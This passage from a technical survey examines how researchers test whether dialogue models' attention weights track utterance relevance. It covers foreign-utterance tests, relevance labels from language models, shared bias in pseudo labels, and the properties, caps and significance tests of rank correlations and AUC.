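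Some of the foreign utterances are random lines from other conversations. In two other versions of the test, Xing and Gulla insert the same pair of sentences into every conversation, at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of the history. One version uses common words ("Why should I help you?" and "I have my right"), and the other uses words that are rare in the Ubuntu data ("Would you have lunch?" and "I should have lunch").

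One of the models Xing and Gulla tested, StaticUI, combines static attention with an extra recurrent network that summarizes the utterances for the decoder. For the pair with common words, the baseline version, which was not trained with foreign utterances, had a ratio of 0.32 at the beginning, 0.75 in the middle and 1.32 at the end. The sentences are the same each time, so the fourfold increase comes from their position. Xing and Gulla attribute it to the recurrent network, which gives more weight to recent utterances, and they rely mainly on the results for the middle.

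A rule that sets the weights by position alone, ignoring the words, shows how much position can explain. For example, the rule could be applied to a history of four original utterances with two foreign ones added.

| Weights | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising in equal steps (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6) | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| Rising by 40% per utterance | 0.34 | 0.81 | 2.60 |
| StaticUI, common words | 0.32 | 0.75 | 1.32 |

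Both rules nearly reproduce StaticUI's low ratio at the beginning, so that ratio is not evidence that the model recognizes foreign utterances. The middle is not fully neutral either, because if weights rise faster and faster towards the post, the ratio there falls below 1 without any sensitivity to content. The ratio at the end is well below what either rule gives, even though it looks like the model's worst failure. StaticUI may therefore give foreign utterances somewhat less weight, but not enough to offset their favourable position.

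The detailed scores are consistent with this. Foreign utterances at the beginning scored 24.3% on average, against 42.2% for the first original utterance. The second figure is identical in the tests with common and rare words, so it probably comes from undisturbed conversations, where that utterance was first. If so, the utterances being compared were in nearly the same position, and the original scored higher. At the end of the history, the foreign utterances scored 77.2% and the last original one 69.5%. Xing and Gulla write that foreign utterances at the end receive less attention than the original ones, but their figures for this model show the opposite.

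A more basic limitation is that the test counts every original utterance as important. The conversation that opens Xing and Gulla's paper begins with "Haha sucker." and "?" before the speakers turn to updating a system. Xing and Gulla describe these two utterances as irrelevant to the main topic, but the test would count both as important.

Two different models can get the same ratio. Suppose two of four original utterances are relevant, and attention to the post is excluded. One model gives 0.40 to each relevant utterance and 0.05 to each irrelevant original and each of the two foreign utterances. Another gives 0.225 to every original utterance and 0.05 to each foreign one. The originals average 0.225 in both cases, so both models have a ratio of 0.05/0.225, or about 0.22. Only the first model gives relevant original utterances more weight than irrelevant ones, which is what human labels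 would test.

Xing and Gulla also trained models to do better on the test by inserting random utterances from other conversations into the training data and penalizing any attention to them. They acknowledge that the test also inserts foreign utterances, but argue that it would be difficult for the test to favour their method because these utterances differ from those in training. They add that the ratio compares utterances within the history, so a model cannot lower it merely by moving attention to the post.

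The reply rules out memorized sentences as an explanation, but the models may have learned only to spot a line from another conversation, without getting better at ranking the original utterances. The pairs with common and rare words are a harder test because they do not occur in the training data, but each version uses only one pair.

When Xing and Gulla used the same insertion probability of 0.7 in training and testing, StaticUI's ratio for random utterances fell from 0.76 to 0.67 with the penalty. It fell to 0.70 in a control model that saw the inserted utterances in training but received no penalty, so exposure alone accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. Perplexity on ordinary conversations was 44.6 for the baseline and 44.9 for the model trained with the penalty, so there is no sign that the change in attention improved the model's predictions.

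### Labels from language models

Researchers can also ask a language model the question they would put to an annotator. In *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation*, GPT-4o received one past utterance, the user's latest query and the reference response, and judged whether the utterance was helpful for producing the response. Each prompt included only one past utterance because long prompts make such judgments less reliable, but an utterance like "yes, that one" is hard to judge without the question before it.

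Three people checked 50 of these labels from each of two datasets of long conversations. The majority accepted 92% of the labels for Multi-Session Chat (MSC) and 90% for REALTALK. Agreement between the checkers looks very different on the two datasets when measured by kappa:

| | MSC | REALTALK |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o labels accepted by the majority | 92% | 90% |
| Agreement between checkers | 0.920 | 0.987 |
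| Fleiss' kappa | 0.527 | 0.921 |

The checkers saw GPT-4o's label and marked it correct or incorrect. If kappa measures agreement on those marks, the published figures fit exactly with 14 "incorrect" marks out of 150 in each dataset. One of the three checkers would then have disagreed with the other two on six items in MSC, where kappa is 0.527, and on one item in REALTALK, where it is 0.921. That difference of five items accounts for the whole gap in kappa. When one answer is rare, most agreement is expected by chance, so a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa.

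The accuracy figures are uncertain too. With 46 correct labels out of 50, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 97%. The checkers saw the label first, which may have made them more inclined to accept it. A useless labeller can also have high overall accuracy. If 90% of past utterances are unhelpful, a model that always answers "not helpful" is right 90% of the time.

Even rare labeling errors matter when a conversation contains many utterances. GPT-4o found at least one helpful utterance ten or more turns back in 70.8% of 500 MSC conversations, which the paper presents as evidence that responses often depend on distant context. Suppose a conversation has 50 utterances that far back, none of them helpful, and the model has a 2% chance of wrongly marking each one as helpful, independently of the others. It would still mark at least one as helpful in 64% of such conversations (1 −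 0.98⁵⁰). A check of 50 labels is too small to rule out a 2% error rate.

Web search provides more evidence on language-model labels, as large sets of human judgments exist there. UMBRELA is a prompt for having a language model rate a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3. In *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) ran it with four other models and compared the results with those published for GPT-4o. The table gives their figures for a 2023 test collection with 25 queries and 35 search systems. The binary kappa treats ratings of 0 and 1 as one category and ratings of 2 and 3 as the other. The last column gives the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between the search systems' rankings based on human labels and those based on the model's labels.

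| Model | Kappa, four ratings | Kappa, binary | Correlation of system rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.985 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.262 | 0.371 | 0.989 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.233 | 0.391 | 0.993 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.187 | 0.315 | 0.989 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.062 | 0.209 | 0.971 |

FLAN-T5-large's individual ratings agree little with people's, but they put the search systems in almost the same order because each system's score is an average over many labels, in which random errors largely cancel out. In dialogue, language-model labels may also be good enough to show which of several models has attention weights that agree better with relevance on average over hundreds of conversations, but too unreliable to show whether the top-weighted utterance in one conversation is the relevant one. Farzi and Dietz note that the prompt would have to be adapted for conversations, so these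 numbers don't carry over directly. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

A second language model used as a judge isn't always independent of the first. Farzi and Dietz describe DeepSeek V3 as trained on data that GPT-4o generated, so the two may make the same mistakes. The labeling procedure can also introduce errors in one direction. When Farzi and Dietz's program found no valid rating in a model's output, it recorded a 0, or irrelevant, which happened in 1.6% to 1.9% of cases for LLaMA-3-8B.

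### Random errors and shared bias

The attenuation formula covers only random errors, which always pull a correlation towards zero. Pseudo labels often also contain errors that they share with the attention weights, most likely because of word overlap. Training teaches a dialogue model to predict the words of the reference response, and an utterance that contains some of those words helps it do so. A pseudo label based on similarity to the response is also higher for such an utterance. The label and the attention weight can therefore both be high for a greeting that no person would call relevant.

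Suppose, for simplicity, that word overlap is unrelated to relevance as people judge it. The attention weights have a correlation of 0.2 with human relevance and 0.6 with overlap, and the pseudo labels have a correlation of 0.6 with each. If nothing else connects them, the correlation between weights and pseudo labels is

$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.48 .$$

If the pseudo labels' errors were random, their correlation with attention would have been 0.12. Because attention and the pseudo labels are both higher where there is overlap, the correlation is 0.48, more than twice the true correlation of 0.2 between attention and human relevance. Correcting for attenuation would make the estimate even less accurate. A researcher who knew that the pseudo labels correlate at 0.6 with human relevance, and assumed their errors were random, would divide 0.48 by 0.6 and report 0.80.

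Human labels for a random subsample of conversations can reveal both problems. The annotators should not see the pseudo labels, and they should judge utterances with negative labels as well as positive ones. *Mining Missing Hyperlinks from Human Navigation Traces* (2015), a study of links between Wikipedia articles, had ten people rate each candidate link and found that a large share of those the automatic labels had rejected were good. Mo and colleagues' labels contain about ten negatives for every positive. If all the positives were right and just 5% of the negatives were wrong, the labels would miss a third of all relevant utterances.

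To tell random errors from shared bias, researchers can divide the utterances that people marked irrelevant by their pseudo label. If the pseudo labels' errors are random, average attention should be about the same in both groups. If the utterances wrongly pseudo-labeled as relevant get more attention, the pseudo labels and the attention weights probably share a bias. This test requires good human labels, ideally from several annotators, because some apparent errors in the pseudo labels will be the annotators' mistakes.

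The subsample also allows a correction. Let $\bar r$ be the average correlation per conversation between attention and a set of labels. Then

$$\bar r_{\text{corrected}} = \bar r_{\text{pseudo, all}} + \left( \bar r_{\text{human, sub}} - \bar r_{\text{pseudo, sub}} \right).$$

If the average is 0.48 with pseudo labels over 2,000 conversations, and a subsample of 200 gives 0.50 with pseudo labels and 0.25 with human ones, the corrected estimate is 0.48 + (0.25 − 0.50) = 0.23. The correction covers both random errors and shared bias because both affect the difference between the two subsample averages. It only adjusts the pseudo labels to the human ones, so disagreement among annotators still lowers the result.

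The corrected estimate is more precise than one from the 200 human-labelled conversations alone only if the pseudo labels give results close enough to those from human labels. Suppose the correlation between attention and relevance labels varies across conversations with a standard deviation of 0.5, whichever labels are used. The human labels alone then give a standard error of 0.035. If the results from the two kinds of label have a correlation of 0.8 across conversations, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.025. If that correlation is only 0.3, the standard error rises to about 0.043, and the researchers would do better to use the human labels alone.

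## Computing and reading the rank correlation

Most researchers use a rank correlation to measure how well utterances' importance scores agree with their relevance labels. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, which suits attention weights because an utterance with a weight of 0.40 is not necessarily twice as relevant as one with 0.20. The correlation runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order), but yes-or-no labels narrow that range.

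### One conversation worked through

Suppose a model reads a context of five utterances, and an annotator marks the oldest one and the post as relevant.

| Utterance | Attention weight | Label | Rank by weight | Rank by label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 0.10 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 (post) | 0.40 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 |

Kendall's tau compares utterances two at a time. A pair is concordant if the utterance with the larger weight also has the larger label, and discordant if it has the smaller label. Five utterances make ten pairs, and four of these have equal labels, so they are neither. In the other six, the post outranks all three irrelevant utterances (three concordant pairs), while the oldest utterance outranks only utterance 2 (one concordant pair, two discordant). With $C = 4$ concordant and $D = 2$ discordant pairs,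 the simplest version of the coefficient is

$$\tau_a = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{4 - 2}{10} = 0.20 .$$

*Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021), which compares ways of evaluating explanations, uses this version. The four pairs with equal labels add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator. Tau-b adjusts for such ties:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_{\text{label}})(C + D + T_{\text{weight}})}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{10 \times 6}} = 0.26 .$$

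$T_{\text{label}}$ is the number of pairs tied only in their labels, here 4, and $T_{\text{weight}}$ the number tied only in their weights, here 0.

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks. Utterances with the same label share the average of the ranks they occupy, so the three irrelevant ones each get 2 and the two relevant ones 4.5. The mean rank is 3 in both columns. The products of the deviations from it add up to 2.5, and the squared deviations to 10 for the weights and 7.5 for the labels, so

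$$\rho = \frac{2.5}{\sqrt{10 \times 7.5}} = 0.29 .$$

Many papers print a shortcut instead, $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between an utterance's two ranks. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022) give it in *PoE* for comparing automatic ratings of dialogue responses with human ones. The shortcut is exact only when there are no ties. Here it gives 0.375 instead of 0.29. If all five weights were equal, every utterance would have rank 3 by weight and the shortcut would give 0.625, even though the model would not have ranked the utterances at all. Because binary labels produce ties, a study that uses them should compute the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

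The fourth measure is AUC, the area under a curve that plots true against false positives. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen relevant utterance has a larger weight than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting as half. The relevant utterance has the larger weight in four of the six pairs, so AUC is 0.67. A value of 0.50 means no association.

Guo, Huang and Kong (2026), in *PMIScore*, tested a score for how well a response fits its context. They used AUC where the answer was yes or no (whether the response was the true one or came from elsewhere) and Spearman's rho where people had graded the response's relevance.

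A recency baseline scores the utterances 1 to 5 from oldest to newest. In this conversation, it ranks the post above all three irrelevant utterances and the oldest utterance below all three, so both taus and rho are 0 and AUC is 0.50. The model does better only because it gives the oldest utterance more weight than the second.

### Why yes-or-no labels cap the coefficient

If the model had ranked both relevant utterances above all the others, tau-b would have been only 0.77. The labels tie the three irrelevant utterances, but the weights rank them, and this difference keeps tau-b below 1.

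The cap follows from counting pairs. With $m$ relevant utterances among $n$, there are $m(n-m)$ pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant utterance. A flawless ranking makes all of them concordant, so $C = m(n-m)$ and $D = 0$. If no weights are tied, $T_{\text{weight}} = 0$, and $C + D + T_{\text{label}}$ equals the total number of pairs, $n(n-1)/2$. Then

$$\tau_b^{\max} = \frac{m(n-m)}{\sqrt{\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \cdot m(n-m)}} = \sqrt{\frac{2m(n-m)}{n(n-1)}} .$$

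For rho, the best case puts the relevant utterances in the top $m$ ranks, where their average rank is $(n-m)/2$ above the mean. Replacing the label ranks with plain zeros and ones does not change a correlation, so the covariance term is $m(n-m)/2$. The squared deviations add up to $n(n^2-1)/12$ for the weight ranks and $m(n-m)/n$ for the labels. Dividing by the square root of their product gives

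$$\rho^{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{3m(n-m)}{n^2-1}} .$$

| Relevant utterances | Highest tau-b | Highest rho |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 1 of 20 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

A tau-b of 0.45 is therefore the highest possible score for a ten-utterance context with one relevant utterance, but a mediocre score for a five-utterance context with two. A model can also appear to get worse as conversations get longer simply because the maximum possible score has fallen.

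AUC has no such cap because it counts only the pairs that the labels put in order. A flawless ranking always scores 1. With binary labels and no tied weights, the other coefficients are rescaled versions of it:

$$\tau_b = (2\,\mathrm{AUC} - 1)\,\tau_b^{\max}, \qquad \rho = (2\,\mathrm{AUC} - 1)\,\rho^{\max} .$$

In the example, $2\,\mathrm{AUC} - 1$ is 0.33. Multiplying this by 0.77 gives the tau-b of 0.26, and by 0.87 the rho of 0.29. Rho is larger than tau-b whenever a context has more than two utterances, so for the same rankings, the association will seem stronger in a study that reports rho than in one that reports tau-b.

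The cap can greatly affect how a published rho should be read. *Contextual Knowledge Learning For Dialogue Generation* (Zheng, Milic-Frayling and Zhou, 2023) describes a dialogue model that multiplies its attention by a learned weight for each utterance. The paper's pseudo labels mark two utterances as relevant: the post and the utterance that shares the most words with the response. Spearman's rho between the learned weights and these labels was 0.67. If this is an average over five-utterance contexts with two positive labels each, it corresponds to an AUC of 0.89. In ten-utterance contexts, also with two positive labels, rho could not exceed 0.70, and 0.67 would correspond to an AUC of 0.98.

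The cap applies only when the weights have no ties. Weights of 0.35, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.35 would have a tau-b of 1 with the labels in the example, while weights of 0.36, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.34 would have a tau-b of 0.77, even though both sets separate the relevant utterances from the rest equally well.

*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes the same difficulty in machine translation evaluation, where researchers correlate automatic quality scores with human ones. In its example, people rate six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Automatic scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 put no pair in the wrong order but have a tau-b of only 0.77. Scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1 reverse the two best translations but have a slightly higher tau-b of 0.78.

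Deutsch and colleagues prefer the second score and propose a measure that rewards it, the share of pairs that the automatic score either orders correctly or correctly ties. Their human ratings come from experts who count errors, so two translations with no errors are equally good. A label of "not related" is much coarser, and an annotator who gives it to both a greeting and an abandoned side question has not judged them equally irrelevant. The measure should not penalize a model for ranking one above the other. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about ratings on a five-point scale, where ties may be less reliable. For binary relevance labels, AUC is the better choice.

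### When all labels or all weights are equal

If an annotator marks every utterance as relevant, or none, every pair has tied labels, so tau-b becomes 0 divided by 0. Rho is undefined because the labels do not vary, and AUC is undefined because no pair has one relevant and one irrelevant utterance. Only tau-a still has a value, which is 0 whatever the weights are.

Software usually returns "not a number" in such cases, and researchers drop the conversation from the average. Every model loses the same conversations, because the labels are the same for each model. But this removes the conversations in which no earlier turn matters, and those may be the ones where researchers most want to know what attention does. A study should report how many conversations it dropped this way.

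Dropping conversations because the weights are equal is more of a problem, since a model can then improve its average by producing ties. Deutsch and colleagues showed this by sorting the scores of Metric-X, a translation metric, into a few equal-width buckets, so that similar translations received identical scores. Tau-b became undefined for many source sentences, and the average over the rest rose substantially.

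Rounding could make all the attention weights in a conversation equal, which leaves tau-b and rho undefined. Suppose a model has a tau-b of 0.50 in six conversations and −0.50 in four, for an average of 0.10. If rounding makes the weights equal in those four and they are dropped, the average rises to 0.50. A conversation with equal weights and varied labels should therefore stay in the average with a tau-b or rho of 0, the value for no association. AUC needs no special rule because it is already 0.50, its value for no association, when the weights are equal.

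### Averaging over conversations or pooling utterances

With hundreds of conversations, researchers can compute a coefficient for each one and average the results, or they can pool all the utterances and compute a single coefficient. Averaging tests whether the model ranks the utterances within each conversation in the right order. Pooling also compares utterances from different conversations, which no annotator did.

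Pooling can create a correlation from length alone. If a model spreads its attention evenly, every utterance gets 0.50 in a two-utterance context and 0.10 in a ten-utterance context. If each context has one relevant utterance, half of the utterances at 0.50 are relevant, but only a tenth of those at 0.10 are.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight 0.10 | 1 | 9 |

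Neither conversation shows any association. But half of the utterances with the larger weight are relevant, against a tenth of those with the smaller weight. For a table of this kind, rho and tau-b are the same number:

$$\frac{1 \times 9 - 1 \times 1}{\sqrt{2 \times 10 \times 2 \times 10}} = \frac{8}{20} = 0.40 .$$

Using AUC does not help, since the pooled AUC is 0.70. Xing and Gulla's correction for context length removes the correlation in this example because every utterance then scores 100%.

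Pooling can also hide an association. Suppose one context has a relevant utterance with a weight of 0.40 and two irrelevant ones with 0.30 each, and another has six relevant utterances with 0.12 each and four irrelevant ones with 0.07 each. Within each context, every relevant utterance has a higher weight than every irrelevant one, but the pooled AUC is only 0.71 because the irrelevant utterances in the short context outrank the relevant ones in the long context.

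Evidence from machine translation suggests that this problem is real. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) examines "sentinel" metrics, which other researchers had built to expose unfair evaluation measures. One sentinel sees only the source sentence and another sees only a reference translation, so each gives the same score to every translation of a sentence. Both scored exactly 0 under two evaluation measures, but under a third they scored 0.26 and 0.25, ranking 13th and 15th among the metrics compared. The third measure probably rewards metrics for separating easy sentences from hard ones, much as a pooled correlation rewards separating short contexts from long ones.

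Some evidence favors pooling. Gao and colleagues compared twelve measures, combining four ways of grouping scores with three correlation coefficients, on 30 sets of human ratings of generated text. Pooling with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation was best at telling two automatic metrics apart and at ranking the metrics the same way on two halves of the data. Both properties are useful, but a measure with a steady bias can also have them. Their data also has the same number of outputs for every input, whereas conversations differ in length.

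Averaging tau-b across conversations has two problems. First, each conversation counts equally, although a context of two utterances, one of them relevant, can only produce a coefficient of −1 or 1 (unless the weights tie), while a long context gives a much finer-grained result. Second, the maximum tau-b varies between conversations. If half of the contexts have one relevant utterance out of two and the other half have one out of ten, a model that ranks every relevant utterance first averages 0.72. Averaging AUC instead avoids the second problem.

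Researchers have to state which method they used. Gao and colleagues compared twelve measures and found that no two ranked the automatic metrics the same way, and that the differences were greater when the grouping changed. They also found that some studies did not clearly describe their grouping. Translation researchers are still discussing the choice, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares grouped and ungrouped measures again.

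### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Ye, He and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism*, studied an image-recognition network whose attention module assigns a weight to each feature channel. For 10,000 test images, they compared these weights with two gradient-based measures of each channel's importance. Most images had a Kendall correlation of about 0.05 but a cosine similarity above 0.7.

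The two results do not conflict. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of numbers without first subtracting their averages, so any two lists of positive numbers have a positive cosine similarity. For two long lists of independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is about 0.75. In the five-utterance example, the cosine similarity between weights and labels is 0.66. Equal weights would have scored 0.63, so nearly all of the 0.66 arises because no weight or label is negative. The Kendall correlation supports Ye and colleagues' conclusion that attention and importance were only weakly consistent.

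Unlike the low Kendall figure, a correlation between averages can make a weak association look strong. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, studied models that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They ranked the word vectors in each text by attention weight, grouped vectors of the same rank across texts, and estimated how much information each group contained about the model's output. They then correlated the groups' average attention weights with these estimates.

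The correlations averaged 0.80 for additive attention (which Bahdanau and colleagues introduced), 0.74 for a deeper variant and 0.45 for dot-product attention, which Transformers use. Additive attention reached 0.88 with one type of encoder and 0.92 with another. Over the test set as a whole, information tends to fall as attention falls, but these values do not measure how often the ranking is right in a single text.

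Averages can correlate perfectly even when attention barely predicts relevance within individual conversations. Suppose each of many three-utterance conversations has one relevant utterance, which gets the largest weight in 36% of them, the second-largest in 33% and the smallest in 31%. Average relevance falls steadily with attention rank, so the rank correlation between the averages is 1. But the average AUC per conversation is 0.525, barely better than chance. Machine translation shows a milder version of this gap. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites correlations between human ratings and BLEU above 0.9 when both are averaged over each translation system's output, and below 0.5 for single sentences.

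Some researchers object to ranks altogether. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) compared several methods that score the words of a text by importance. Scores that differed only slightly often produced quite different rankings, which greatly lowered Kendall's tau, so the paper recommends Pearson's correlation between the raw scores. This helps in a long text, where a few words have high scores and the order of the rest is mostly noise. It helps less in a short context with nearly even attention, because Pearson's correlation ignores the overall size of the differences. Suppose only the first of three utterances is relevant, and their weights are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. The correlation with the human judgments is 0.94. Swapping the first and last weights changes it to −0.76, although no weight changes by more than 0.03.

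Wen and colleagues found lower correlations in models with more uniform attention, and they advise against interpreting attention without considering how far apart the weights are. A study of dialogue models could report the typical gap between the two largest weights alongside the correlation.

### Looking only at the top of the ranking

A reader who uses attention to find the evidence for a reply will look at the one or two highest-ranked utterances and ignore the rest. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) notes a common criticism of Kendall's tau, that it is unrealistic to expect full rankings of token importance to correlate. The criticism is stronger for a text of 200 words than for a context of five utterances, but the top of the ranking matters most in both.

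Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-weighted utterances that are relevant. Recall at $k$ is the share of all relevant utterances that appear among those $k$. For the five-utterance example:

| $k$ | Precision, model | Recall, model | Precision, recency | Recall, recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
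| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The model and the recency baseline score the same up to $k = 3$ because both rank the last three utterances first. Both have perfect precision at 1. Precision and recall at $k$ are easy to understand but discard much of the ranking. With $m$ relevant utterances, precision at $k$ cannot exceed $m/k$ when $k$ is larger than $m$, and recall at $k$ cannot exceed $k/m$ when $k$ is smaller. A random choice has an expected precision of $m/n$, or 0.40 here, so precision has to be compared with the share of utterances that are relevant.

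Papers do not always use the names "precision" and "recall" in this way. Zheng and colleagues also ranked sentences of background knowledge, and they report "P@N", the percentage of cases in which the single best sentence is among the first N. This is recall by the usual definitions. Precision and recall are equal at N = 1, where the figure rose from about 17.5% for the original order to around 30% for the model's. As N grows, recall cannot fall, whereas precision can be at most 1/N because only one sentence is correct.

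Top-weighted correlations are a compromise. They use the whole ranking but penalize errors near the top more heavily. Wen and colleagues used a weighted version of Kendall's tau in which the attention scores themselves determine how much each rank counts. This creates a difficulty when the aim is to compare attention with human labels. One simple version counts each pair of a relevant and an irrelevant utterance in proportion to the product of their two weights. In the example, the concordant pairs then add up to 0.205 and the discordant ones to 0.045, so

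$$\frac{0.205 - 0.045}{0.205 + 0.045} = 0.64 ,$$

compared with 0.33 when all six pairs count equally. The model's one real mistake is to give the oldest utterance too little weight, and that low weight is what makes the mistake cheap. A recency baseline with weights proportional to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 scores 0.67 on this measure, slightly better than the model, although it has as many discordant pairs as concordant ones. Weighting the pairs by graded human labels, where a study has them, avoids the problem.

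### Baselines for comparison

Whether a coefficient of 0.30 is impressive depends on what a ranking made without any understanding of the conversation would score. The recency baseline is essential because a rule that always picks the post would have a precision at 1 of about 0.80 on the labels that Zhang and colleagues collected for ReCoSa.

Leaving the post out makes the test harder. In the five-utterance example, the remaining weights are 0.10, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, and only the oldest utterance is relevant. The model ranks it above only one of the three irrelevant utterances, so AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.33. The model appeared better than chance only because it ranked the post first. It still beats the recency baseline, which scores 0 on the same four utterances, but a random ranking would do better than both on average. Recency should be less of a concern in the ReCoSa data once the post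 is removed, because Zhang and colleagues report that the relevant utterances before it were spread roughly evenly over distances from the response.

The pseudo labels of Zheng and colleagues always mark the post as relevant, so ranking by recency has a guaranteed advantage. If the other positive label in a five-utterance context is equally likely to fall on any of the four earlier utterances, ranking by recency puts the post first and places the other relevant utterance no better than chance, for an average AUC of 0.75 and a rho of 0.43. When the post itself shares the most words with the response, it is the only positive label, and recency ranks the context perfectly, with a rho of 0.71. When Zheng and colleagues trained their model without the loss term that fits the utterance weights to the labels, its rho was 0.47. Recency alone could account for all of that correlation in contexts of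 about this length.

A second useful baseline ranks utterances by the words they share with the response or the post. Using the response tests whether the labels and weights both follow word overlap, but a model writing its own reply has not seen those words. Using the post avoids this problem. If attention matches the labels better than recency does but no better than word overlap does, the model may have learned little more than to match words. Overlap with the response would be a poor baseline for the labels of Zheng and colleagues, because they derived the labels from it.

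Researchers should compute each baseline on the same conversations as the model, treat ties in the same way, and average the per-conversation differences. In the example, the model's AUC is 0.17 higher than the recency baseline's. Whether an average difference of this size could arise by chance depends on the number of conversations and how much the difference varies between them.

Agreement between human annotators gives a high reference point for the model's correlation. Researchers can treat one annotator's labels as if they were a model's scores and correlate them with another annotator's labels, or with the majority label of the other annotators. Suppose a second annotator labels the five utterances 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, marking utterance 3 in addition to those the first annotator marked. Tau-b between the two sets of labels is 0.67, compared with 0.26 for the model.

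That comparison is unfair to the model. The second annotator's labels contain ties, so their tau-b with the first annotator's labels could have reached 1. The model's weights have no ties, which limits their tau-b to 0.77. AUC removes this advantage. The second annotator orders four of the six pairs correctly and ties the other two, for an AUC of 0.83. The model's AUC of 0.67 is halfway between that and the 0.5 expected from a random ranking.

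## Testing whether the correlation is significant

The model in the five-utterance example has an AUC of 0.67, but random weights would do at least as well four times out of ten. The annotator marked two of the five utterances as relevant, which is one of ten possible pairs. Four of those pairs, including the annotator's, would give the model an AUC of 0.67 or more.

The proportion 0.40 is a p-value, the probability of getting a coefficient at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis here is that weights and labels are unrelated, so every pair of utterances was equally likely to be the relevant one. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure how strong the association is. The value 0.40 is one-sided because it includes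 only agreement between weights and labels. A two-sided p-value, which also includes equally strong disagreement, would be 0.80.

Statistical software often uses a formula instead of counting. For Spearman's rho, the usual one is

$$t = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}},$$

which the software compares with Student's t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. Yu and Hutson (2020), in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*, point out that this is justified only if the data are approximately normal, and yes-or-no labels are not. If the model had ranked both relevant utterances first, rho would be 0.87 and the formula would give a one-sided p-value of 0.029. Only one of the ten picks produces that result, so the correct value is 0.10.

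The formula can also give a p-value that is too large. If only one utterance is relevant and attention ranks it first, $t = \sqrt{3}$ for a context of any length, so the p-value never falls below 0.04. The correct value is $1/n$, or 0.01 for 100 utterances.

### Why one conversation is usually too short

If $m$ of $n$ utterances are relevant and no weights are tied, a random ranking puts all the relevant ones first with probability

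$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{m}} = \frac{m!\,(n-m)!}{n!} .$$

No ranking can have a smaller one-sided p-value than this.

| Relevant utterances | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.20 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.10 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.05 |
| 2 of 7 | 0.048 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 of 20 | 0.05 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.004 |

When only one utterance in a context is relevant, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level needs at least 20 utterances, and a two-sided test needs at least 40. In a five-utterance context, the correlation cannot reach significance even if the model's attention matches the human judgments perfectly.

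Longer conversations need a weaker correlation to reach significance, so the share of conversations with a significant correlation depends heavily on their length. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) correlated attention weights with gradient scores within each text and noted that the share of significant results "largely depends on input length". Their sentence pairs averaged 14 tokens and had a mean Kendall correlation of 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the class, and 46% to 57% of the correlations were significant. Their news articles averaged 761 tokens and had a mean correlation of only 0.20, but 99% of the correlations were significant. By the usual normal approximation, a two-sided test requires a correlation of about 0.39 for 14 tokens and 0.05 for 761.

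### Why pooled utterances give the wrong p-value

Combining conversations solves the problem of each one being too short, but researchers cannot pool all the utterances and use the textbook formula for significance, which requires independent observations. The weights in one conversation are not independent because they always add up to 1, so any four of five weights determine the fifth. If no position is favoured, any two weights in a context of $n$ utterances have a correlation of $-1/(n-1)$, or −0.25 for five utterances.

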